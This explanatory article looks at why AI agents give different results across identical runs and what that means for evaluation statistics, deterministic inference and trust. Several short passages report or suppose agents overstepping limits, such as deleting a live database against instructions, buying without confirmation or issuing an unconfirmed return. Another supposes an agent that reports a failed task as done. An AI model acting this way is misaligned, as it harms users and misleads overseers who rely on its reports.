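# Run-to-run inconsistency in AI agents and what it does to evaluation, safety claims and trust

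## What a run is and why two runs can differ

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it ends a task. Its tools can include a web browser, a database or a program that executes code. An agent given the same task twice can take different actions the second time and reach a different result. This inconsistency affects anyone who tests agents, vouches for their safety, investigates their accidents or gives them work.

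Suppose a small firm has an agent that operates its accounting software. The task is to add Harlow Design as a company customer and enter a $4,000 invoice to it, dated 20 March. A tester has the agent attempt the task ten times, restoring the accounts to the same state before each attempt. Seven attempts leave the accounts correct, and the other three fail. In attempt 3, the agent dates the invoice 19 March. In attempt 6, it types the contact person's name into the customer form, so the software files the customer as a private individual, Dana Harlow, and the invoice goes to that person instead of the company. In attempt 9, the agent adds the customer, cannot find the page for invoices, and gives up. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of test tasks in which agents operate business software through a browser, documents real failures of all three kinds.

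Each of the ten attempts is a run, which is one complete attempt by an agent at one task from a fixed starting state. If the tester did not restore the accounts after the first run, the second would begin with Harlow Design already on the customer list, which would make it a different task. A run's trajectory is the ordered record of everything the model wrote and everything the tools returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, uses "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory.

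A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides that seven runs succeeded and three failed. The tester could use a program that compares the final accounts with a correct copy. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents for a shop and an airline, grades largely in this way and also checks that the agent gave the customer the necessary information. Comparing end states ignores what the agent says about its work, which is useful because the agent in the ninth run might well report the job as done. But, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison can miss a case where the agent produces the right database while breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

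So the figure of seven depends partly on the grader. If the comparison skipped dates, the third run would pass and the tester would report eight. If a language model did the grading, it might pass a run today and fail the same run tomorrow. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the grader as a separate source of variation and want the log to include its input, rubric and decision.

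### How an agent works

The agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools and the loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the bookkeeping agent would work in much the same way.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's task. Software turns this text into tokens, numbers that each stand for a word or a piece of a word. The model uses these to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the text, and the model computes again. The resulting text is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as "type Harlow Design into the company field".

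The scaffold carries out that request, because the model cannot, and appends the result (the form as it now looks, or an error message) to the prompt. This lengthens the model's context, which is all the text it has to work from. The model produces its next piece of text from the longer context, the scaffold executes the next tool call, and the loop repeats. The loop ends when the model writes a message that contains no tool call, or when the scaffold stops it at a limit on steps, time or cost.

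Bolin notes that each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. The Codex engineers want this because it saves computation, but it also explains much of how a small difference between two runs can grow into a large one. In the sixth run of the bookkeeping task, everything may have gone as usual up to the customer form, where the model wrote "Dana" into a field that it left blank in the other nine runs. The form then offered only personal names for the customer's display name. The model chose one, the software created the wrong type of customer, and every later step started from a context in which the customer already existed and seemed to be in order. *SaaS-Bench* describes a real case like this, in which the agent attached two invoices, a payment and a journal entry to a person instead of a company, then checked the balance and found it correct.

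The model may have written "Dana" once and not ten times because the software picks tokens partly at random, because tiny numerical differences arose in the computation, or because the tools returned something new. Most such differences do no harm. The seven successful runs may also have differed from one another. In some, the agent may have created the customer first, and in others it may have opened a blank invoice and added the customer from there.

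### Consistency, robustness, reproducibility and reliability

Discussions of inconsistent agents use four words that sound nearly interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them so.

Consistency means getting the same result on identical input. It applies to outcomes (whether the runs agree on success or failure) and to trajectories (whether they take the same actions in the same order). The bookkeeping agent's seven successes agree in outcome even where their trajectories differ. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. Seven successes in ten runs give a low score of 0.4², or 0.16.

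An agent that fails all ten runs scores 1, because the runs all agree. If the bookkeeping agent had no permission to open the invoice page, it would fail every time, and the firm would soon learn to enter invoices by hand. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), another test of agents, uses "consistency" more narrowly, to mean producing the same *correct* outcome each time. By that definition, an agent that always fails has no consistency. The definition based only on agreement seems preferable, because it separates whether an agent varies from whether it performs well.

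Two runs of the same task do not always give the agent identical input. In *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer. The task and the database stay the same from run to run, but the simulated customer words the request differently each time, so the agent does not read the same text. When two such runs differ, part of the difference may come from the customer's wording.

Robustness is the ability to get the same result when someone rewords the input or alters the environment. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, uses the definition from an international standard, which says a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a customer who writes "end my plan" where another would write "cancel my subscription". An agent that handles the second wording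 correctly in ten runs out of ten and the first in none is perfectly consistent on each wording but not robust. An agent can also be robust but inconsistent, as the bookkeeping agent is if it succeeds in about seven runs out of ten however the firm phrases the task.

A result is reproducible if someone else can obtain it. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from the ACM, the main professional society for computing, calls a result reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same experimental setup, and replicated when that team builds its own setup. In both cases the second team has to match the measurement "with stated precision" and over multiple trials. Agents whose runs vary can meet this standard. If a second tester runs the bookkeeping task a few hundred times and gets the same success rate as the first, to within a few percentage points, the rate has been reproduced,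 even though neither tester can predict the next run.

Even a consistent agent's results can be impossible to reproduce if nobody has published what went into them. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes an attempt to choose between two reports on nominally the same model. The reported scores on a well-known test of software repair differed by about ten points. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the developers of the official scaffold had since moved its version label, so "the official scaffold" no longer identified a particular program. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not tell whether the scores were comparable. In their view, the model, scaffold, environment, stopping rule and grader together produce a score, and a reader who doesn't know one of them may be unable to explain a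 gap.

Reliability is the broadest of the four terms. In the definition NIST uses, a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. The survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) counts consistency and robustness as parts of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues add predictability, which is whether the agent can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety, by which they mean that its failures do limited damage.

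These accounts conflict. An agent that always fails, whatever the wording, is consistent, and no rewording makes it worse, but it is not reliable in NIST's sense because it never performs as required. Rabanser and colleagues set out to measure reliability independently of how often the agent succeeds, so a weak agent can score well if it is consistently weak. Both choices are defensible, but "highly reliable" means something quite different under each, so a buyer should ask which is intended.

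### The success probability of a task

We can describe the bookkeeping agent as having some probability p of succeeding in any one run of this task. Nobody can observe p directly, so the tester estimates it as c/n, where c is the number of successes in n runs. Here the estimate is 7/10, or 0.7.

How far off might that be? If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the score of a single run has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent runs has the same mean and a variance n times smaller. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value, is the square root of that:

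standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Using 0.7 for the unknown p and n = 10, the standard error is the square root of 0.021, or about 0.14. If the true p is exactly 0.7 and many testers each carry out ten runs, only about 27% of them will see seven successes. About 15% will see five or fewer, and another 15% will see nine or ten. Two careful testers could therefore describe the same agent differently, one as mediocre and the other as excellent.

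The formula assumes that runs are independent and that p stays constant. A provider who replaced the model halfway through the test without notice would make both the estimate and the margin unreliable. The formula also breaks down at extreme success rates. Ten successes in ten runs give a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the agent never fails, but an agent that fails one run in ten will still pass ten in a row about a third of the time.

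An agent has a separate p for each task. As Anthropic points out, the same agent may succeed in 90% of runs on one task and 50% on another, and an average over many tasks hides this. Suppose two agents both average 70% over ten tasks. The first always succeeds at seven tasks and always fails at the other three, while the second has p = 0.7 on every task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on testing language models, notes that a targeted remedy is possible only when the agent fails the same tasks on every run, because the firm can then identify the three bad tasks and keep the agent away from them.

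### Three people with different problems

For an evaluator who wants a score, variation is mostly noise, which more runs will reduce but which also cost more. If a rival agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten at the same bookkeeping task, the difference of 0.1 is smaller than the standard error of either score, so the evaluator cannot yet tell which agent is better. The evaluator must also decide what to measure, since the chance of at least one success in several runs (pass@k) and the chance that every run succeeds (pass^k) can rank agents differently.

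The user gets one run, and an agent with p = 0.7 will fail in three cases out of ten however precisely the evaluator has measured p. It also matters whether the user can notice the failure. The ninth run leaves an obvious gap where the invoice should be, but the third and sixth look finished, and the firm may discover the errors only when Harlow Design disputes the date or a payment fails to match.

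Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. After one bad run like these, an investigator would like to repeat the run and watch the failure happen. But if the error with Dana Harlow has a probability of one in ten, a single rerun will miss it nine times out of ten, and ten reruns will all miss it about a third of the time. A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong with the agent, and the investigator depends heavily on somebody having kept the trajectory of the original run.

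## Finding where the variation comes from

An evaluator who wants to know why the bookkeeping agent succeeds in some runs and fails in others would start by switching off the random choice of tokens. This is the easiest source of variation to remove, since a single setting controls it in many systems. Numerical differences in the servers that run the model are harder to remove. Variation can also come from outside the model, through websites, test machines, simulated users and graders, and a provider may change the model itself without telling anyone.

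### Random choice of tokens

The probabilities from which the software picks each token start out as scores that the model computes. A formula that contains the temperature, T, converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. The sum runs over all the tokens, so the probabilities add up to 1. A low temperature widens the gaps between scores and shifts probability towards the highest-scoring token, while a high temperature spreads it more evenly.

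Suppose the agent has reached the first-name field of the customer form and has only three possible next tokens: one that skips the field (score 5), "Dana" (score 3) and "Harlow" (score 2).

| Temperature | Skip the field | "Dana" | "Harlow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the agent would file Harlow Design under Dana's name in about one run in nine, and at 0.5 in about one run in 56. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the formula and takes the token with the highest score.

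A small chance of picking a different token at each step adds up over a run. If the top token has a probability of 99.9% at each of 1,000 steps, the agent will pick it every time in only about 37% of runs.

Setting the temperature to zero is meant to remove random sampling, but many current models do not allow it. Rabanser and colleagues used zero in their tests so that any remaining variation would have another cause, except with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. These models do not let the user choose a temperature, so those tests used each provider's default. The consistency scores therefore probably include the effect of random sampling for some models and not for others, which matters when comparing the two groups.

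Anthropic's API returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or a later model sets a non-default temperature. Anthropic says that a temperature of zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on older models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other companies' models, ignores the setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and returns no error. An evaluator who sets the temperature to zero through OpenRouter could easily believe that the setting had taken effect.

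Another way to control sampling is to set a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. The same seed should lead to the same choices even at a high temperature. OpenAI offered one in 2023 but promised only a "best effort", with outputs that would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and the server configuration all matched. Microsoft warns its customers that some variability is "not uncommon" even then. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports, in the thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI has since marked the seed as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. OpenAI also warns in *Create chat completion*, its reference page for the older interface, that support for settings differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models.

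### Why temperature zero is not enough

Identical prompts often give different text even with the temperature at zero, where the text should be the same. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that coding agents' scores varied from run to run at that setting.

The variation starts with how computers store numbers. A floating-point number keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two answers for the sum of 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230, then loses the second 4 the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Horace He gives a more extreme example in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking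 Machines Lab in September 2025. A program added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A token's score is the result of a very large number of such sums. Adding the numbers in a different order might change the score from 5.0000 to 5.0001, which makes no difference if the next-highest score is 3. But if another token scores 5.00005, the order of addition decides which of the two the software picks.

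A common explanation for why the order differs between two identical requests is that the model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at the same time. If each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on the order in which the cores finish.

Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for the forward pass, the computation that turns the context into scores for the next token. Engineers have mostly removed shared totals from it. Either one core computes a whole sum, or several cores compute partial sums that the software combines in a fixed order. When the lab had a GPU repeat one matrix multiplication 1,000 times, the results matched to the last bit.

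The lab blames batching instead. A server batches many users' requests together to make full use of the GPU. With a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum. With a small batch, some cores would stand idle, so the software splits each sum between several of them, which changes the order of addition. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. If exactly the same set of requests arrived again, the server would return the same outputs, but a single user cannot see or control the other requests, so the results appear random.

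The lab tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. At the next token, 992 went on to "Queens, New York" and eight to "New York City". The lab then replaced the standard kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. The new kernels were batch-invariant, meaning they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with them all 1,000 texts were identical.

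The figure of 80 comes from one prompt on one model, so it is a poor guide to other tasks. The test is much stronger evidence about the cause, because changing only the kernels removed every difference. The first fork was harmless, since both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, but in an agent's run a fork can lead to larger differences, as the one at Dana Harlow's name did.

The older explanation, unpredictable scheduling on the GPU, still seems to be right for at least one operation, and Rabanser and colleagues list it alongside batch size as a source of variation. vLLM is a widely used inference engine (the software that runs a model on a server). According to its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, the engine's deterministic mode has to replace shared totals with a fixed order of addition in a step that serves LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that customise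 a model. An evaluator who tests a model customised this way could therefore see variation from both scheduling and batch size.

### The price of deterministic inference

For most operations, a batch-invariant kernel always divides the work the same way, even when this leaves cores idle. For attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it, the kernel fixes the size of each piece of work. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 to occupy four cores, then use a different number of pieces when the load changes. A batch-invariant kernel with a fixed piece size of 256 always divides them into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

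Leaving cores idle slows generation. In the lab's speed test, a smaller Qwen model on one GPU produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, about 62% longer than the default.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, another inference engine, built on the lab's kernels. On average, this mode was 34% slower than normal mode with two of the three attention libraries tested, and 45% to 55% slower with the third. LMSYS presents the 34% as an improvement on the lab's 62%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the lab generated about 100 tokens per text, while SGLang's developers generated between 1,024 and 8,192. In the hardest of the developers' consistency checks, 50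 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so a run can be repeated exactly even at a higher temperature. This lets an evaluator test the agent reproducibly at the temperature its users will have.

At first SGLang's mode did not cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token and include many of the largest open models. By late 2026 vLLM's list of tested models included several of these, such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. vLLM's feature used to require Nvidia GPUs from the H100 generation or newer, but it now also works on older Nvidia GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips. It is still in beta, and the operator has to switch it on.

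Batch-invariant mode has not always worked. *Batch-invariance*, a student project by Yang, In and Zhang (2025), tested vLLM's first version on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on the project's machines, though it did not test the model for which the developers had claimed batch invariance. A developer's note, *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, describes a later test that failed intermittently on one type of GPU with the mode switched on, and passed on others. An evaluator who depends on determinism should check it on the machine used for the evaluation, by sending the same request many times while other requests keep the server busy.

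All this helps only people who run the model themselves. A customer of a commercial API cannot install different kernels or control the load, and most of the strongest models are available only through such APIs.

Even where it is available, deterministic inference makes runs repeatable without showing how reliably an agent succeeds. If the evaluator also holds the accounting software fixed and uses temperature zero, all ten runs of the invoice task will be identical, so the agent will score either ten out of ten or zero, and the evaluator will have seen only one trajectory. If the firm then writes "20 Mar" instead of "20 March" in its request, the agent may follow another trajectory with another result. Determinism is very useful for debugging, which is what LMSYS recommends it for, but to estimate a success rate the evaluator still needs to let something vary. Rabanser and colleagues concede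 that their own use of temperature zero may overestimate the reliability achievable when an agent needs a higher temperature to do its best work.

### Websites, tools and test machines

A deterministic model gives the same output only if it receives the same input, and tools do not always return the same result. Prices and layout change on a live website. A page that usually loads in a second may take thirty, and the agent then gets an error message instead of the form.

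Hosting a private copy of a website removes the changes in content but not the delays. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on WebArena, a set of tasks on such copies, but left out the map website because it was unreliable. On the shopping website, a plain agent using Gemini 3 Flash succeeded at 54% of tasks in at least one of three runs, but at only 42% in all three. Hajimiri and colleagues attribute such gaps to both the model's servers and the web environment, but these figures do not separate the two.

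When the researchers noticed that a crashed browser or a network fault had spoiled a run, they repeated it immediately. This is reasonable for comparing agents, but it overstates how well the agents will perform for users if the same faults occur in service. Repeating a run is also harder when an agent carries lessons from one task to the next. A timeout on the fifth task changes what the agent has learned by the sixth, and rerunning the fifth task later does not correct the results of the tasks that followed it.

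An agent's results also depend on the machine it is tested on. An agent that writes software usually works in a container, a closed-off environment with its own allowance of memory and processing power. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic varied that allowance across six settings on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. In the strictest setting, the system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, and infrastructure errors spoiled 5.8% of attempts. That fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

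The success rate, by contrast, hardly moved up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. From there to no limit, it rose by almost 4 percentage points, although infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents solve tasks in ways that the limits had ruled out. On one statistical task, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science software, which under tight limits used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and didn't need the software. Which approach succeeds depends on the machine, so scores obtained under tight and generous limits measure somewhat different abilities.

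Scores differed by 6 points between the strictest and most generous settings, which is often more than the gap between adjacent entries at the top of a ranking. The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in existing software. Five times the memory raised the score there by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises evaluators to distrust differences of less than 3 points unless the test configurations are known to match.

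A memory limit that is the same in every run can still make scores vary, because an agent's memory use rises and falls, and a brief peak may cross the limit in one run but not in the next. Anthropic therefore recommends setting two memory figures for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container is shut down. It advises setting them far enough apart to absorb brief peaks but close enough that the score is about the same at either.

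A slow server can make a run fail by pushing it past its time limit. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench gave every task a limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely reach. Anthropic's engineers had the impression that scores changed with the time of day, probably because the API was slower when it was busy, but they did not measure this. Spreading runs over several days would at least prevent one slow afternoon from determining the result.

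Infrastructure problems sometimes prevent runs entirely. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that OpenAI evaluated two of its models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in a version of SWE-bench because of such problems. A score on 477 tasks is not quite comparable with a score on 500, particularly if the missing tasks are unusually hard or easy.

Test tasks also degrade as the software around them changes. Terminal-Bench (2026) altered 28 tasks in version 2.1, and scores rose most on tasks that agents had failed because of these software changes, unsuitable resources or faulty instructions. According to Snorkel AI, a company that contributed to the repairs, one combination of scaffold and model scored 12.1 points higher on the new version. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show what users must redo after a change. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again. If only the second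 changes, they need only regrade the old runs, and if only the third changes, the old results still stand.

### Simulated users and model graders

In *τ-bench*, a language model plays the customer, so the evaluator has two models to control. Setting both to temperature zero on a deterministic server would make the whole conversation repeatable. But the customer replies to what the agent writes, so any small change in the agent's wording may change the reply, and the conversation can drift further from the original with every exchange. A fixed script for the customer would prevent this, but it could not answer questions its author did not foresee. An agent that sensibly asks for the booking number may get an irrelevant reply.

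Variation from the grader is easier to isolate because the evaluator can have a grading model judge one finished trajectory several times without running the agent again. Any disagreement between the verdicts must come from the grader. A deterministic grader would always return the same verdict, though that verdict might be wrong.

### Changes to the model or the scaffold

Evaluators can't control what a provider does to a model between runs. In 2023 OpenAI told customers that it might change its server configuration a few times a year, and it attached an identifier to each response so that they could detect these changes. An identifier like this helps only if the evaluator records it and the provider updates it whenever something relevant changes.

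Other changes are public but easy to miss. On 22 June 2026 OpenRouter began to pass on a previously ignored setting that controls how much effort recent Claude models put into a task. A scaffold that already sent this setting would have started to get different behaviour that day, although nobody had changed the scaffold or the model.

Default settings have a similar effect when an evaluator replaces one model with another. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high effort. A request that omits the effort setting still succeeds after the switch, and the difference shows only in the cost, speed and results. Someone comparing the two models could mistake the effect of the higher setting for greater ability.

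A single run may involve two models. When Claude Fable 5.2 declines a request, Anthropic passes it to an older Claude model if the customer has turned on that option. The older model does not receive Fable 5.2's earlier reasoning. A report that names only Fable 5.2 would then attribute the older model's actions to Fable 5.2.

To catch unannounced changes, an evaluator can periodically repeat a few reference tasks. On a fully deterministic service, one altered word would reveal a change. On an ordinary API the words differ anyway, so the evaluator has to compare success rates, which takes far more runs. If the bookkeeping agent succeeds in about 70% of runs, the difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. A fall from 70% to 50% would stand out, but a fall to 65% would look like chance. Anthropic points out in its guide to agent evaluations that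 teams without regular tests cannot tell real deterioration from noise.

### Separating the sources

An evaluator can find out which source matters most for a particular agent by varying one and keeping the others fixed. Sending the same saved context to the model 50 times shows how much its next action varies when the tools play no part. Running the agent with extra memory and then with its normal allowance shows how much the machine contributes. The separate contributions will not simply sum to the total variation, because one source can affect another. For example, a slow page in one run gives the model a new context, where it may face choices that did not arise in other runs.

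| Source | Who can hold it fixed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of tokens | Whoever runs the model; API customers only where the provider accepts a temperature or seed | Numerical differences between runs |
| Batch size and order of addition | Whoever runs the inference engine | Slower responses; possible faults on untested models or hardware |
| Websites and tools | The evaluator, by hosting a copy and restoring it before each run | Timeouts and crashes; a copy that grows out of date |
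| Memory, processing power and time limits | The evaluator | Brief peaks in memory use; delays at the model's provider |
| Simulated user | The evaluator, with a script or a deterministic model | Unhelpful replies from a script; a model's replies still change when the agent's messages do |
| Model grader | The evaluator, with a deterministic model or a program | Errors that the grader repeats every time |
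| Model version and default settings | The provider; customers can name an exact version and state every setting | Unannounced changes to the servers |
| Scaffold | The evaluator, by keeping one version | Changes by intermediaries such as OpenRouter |

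## Working out how many runs a score needs

Even when an evaluator holds constant everything they can control, a second run will usually produce a different score. Averaging several runs of each task makes the score steadier, but runs cost money, and most published scores use only one run per task. The number of runs needed depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator needs to detect.

### How far one agent's score moves

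Bjarnason and colleagues' finding that scores vary at temperature zero comes from their February 2026 study of this problem. They used SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench that people have screened for quality. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming agents; and Devstral-2, a larger model for the same purpose. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym. The researchers ran each of the six combinations ten times on every task at the model's recommended temperature and ten times at zero, for a total of 60,000 runs.

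A round here means one run of each of the 500 tasks. Each round produces one score, the share of tasks solved, which is what a typical paper reports. The table gives the average score over ten rounds and the standard deviation, which is the typical distance between one round's score and that average.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
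| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten rounds ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 in nano-agent at temperature zero had the widest gap, scoring 60.6% in one round and 66.6% in another. If one laboratory published the first figure and another published the second, readers would probably think the second laboratory had a better agent.

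Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation rose in four of the six rows and stayed the same in two. This is weak evidence that temperature zero makes agents less consistent, because a standard deviation from ten rounds is uncertain by about a quarter. But it does show that numerical effects such as batching are enough to make scores vary. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

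SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the best models' abilities well. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These faults distort the level of a score, but they affect all ten rounds alike, so they cannot explain why an agent's score changes from one round to the next. If anything, they hide variation, because an agent tends to pass every time when it has memorised the solution and fail every time when the test rejects correct solutions.

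The size of the variation applies less well to stronger agents. An agent that averages 95% on 500 tasks cannot have a standard deviation much above 1 point, because it fails too few tasks for its score to vary more. But the differences between agents at that level are also small.

### How one token changes a run

Bjarnason and colleagues looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differ. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd. Temperature zero therefore delays the first difference by a few dozen tokens, but it still falls within about the first 1% of the trajectory.

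The two runs have different contexts from that token on, and each later tool call can increase the difference, as happened after the bookkeeping agent typed "Dana" into the customer form.

One of the tasks is to change the Paginator in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The Paginator divides a long list into pages, and the change should let a program loop over those pages directly. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, the agent guessed which file it needed and searched only there. It put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and failed the task. In the second run, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code, found the right place and succeeded.

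The case shows that runs with the same beginning can end in opposite results, but it does not show that the 94th token caused the difference. The guess in the first run was correct, and the agent might still have placed the code properly. An evaluator could test this by restarting the agent many times from each side of the split and comparing the success rates. Bjarnason and colleagues do not report such a test. They expect variation to grow as tasks get longer, which seems plausible, but they leave longer tasks to future work.

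### The number of runs for a comparison

Suppose an evaluator runs n rounds with each of two agents, A and B, to find out whether A is better. If the score of one round has standard deviation σ, the average of n rounds has variance σ²/n. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, 2σ²/n, so the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n).

The evaluator can report a difference that does not exist. To keep the rate of these false alarms at α, the evaluator ignores any gap smaller than z_α/2 standard errors, or 1.96 standard errors when α is 5%.

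The evaluator can also miss a real difference. If the true difference is δ, the observed gaps scatter around δ, and half of them fall below it. If δ were exactly at the threshold, the evaluator would therefore miss it half the time. To detect it more often, δ has to lie above the threshold by a further z_β standard errors. For a detection rate of 80%, which statisticians call a power of 80%, z_β is 0.84. Adding the two distances gives

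δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) σ √(2/n)

and solving for n gives

n = 2 (z_α/2 + z_β)² σ² / δ²

The median standard deviation that Bjarnason and colleagues observed was 1.5 points. To detect a difference of 1 point, the evaluator needs 36 rounds with each agent (2 × 2.8² × 1.5² = 35.3, rounded up). A difference of 2 points takes a quarter as many, or 9. The table uses the lowest, median and highest standard deviations from the study.

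| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stricter standards raise these numbers. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, detecting a 1-point difference takes 53 rounds instead of 36. With a power of 95%, detecting a 2-point difference takes 15 rounds instead of 9. The smallest entries are also too low unless the evaluator already knows σ from earlier tests, because a single round isn't enough to estimate it.

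An evaluator can estimate σ more precisely from the results on each task than from the scores of whole rounds. If each task has its own success probability p, then σ² is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, divided by the number of tasks. The evaluator can estimate p(1 − p) for each task and use the average in this formula. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs of each, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate from whole-round scores.

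σ grows as a benchmark shrinks. With 100 tasks of the same mix instead of 500, σ would be about 3.4 points, and detecting a difference of 1 point would take 177 rounds. The total is roughly 18,000 runs per agent in both cases.

A firm that tests agents on a single task of its own cannot average results across tasks. By the same reasoning, it would need about 290 runs of each agent to reliably tell apart the two in the bookkeeping example, which had success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8.

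Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured this problem on a task with a graded score. The agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a flight will leave late, and the score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairings of scaffold and model each attempted the task 52 times. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread between the six averages. In comparisons based on three runs of each pairing, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Separating the scaffolds would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A few runs were still useful to someone who only wanted a good program, because they could keep the best one.

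### More runs or more tasks

Thirty-six rounds can show that A beats B on the benchmark's 500 tasks. A buyer usually wants to know how they compare on other tasks of the same kind, which makes the choice of tasks a second source of error. A benchmark that happened to include more easy tasks would have given a higher score.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the tasks count as a random sample from a much larger pool. With N tasks and K runs of each, the variance of the score is

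variance = (V_task + V_rerun / K) / N

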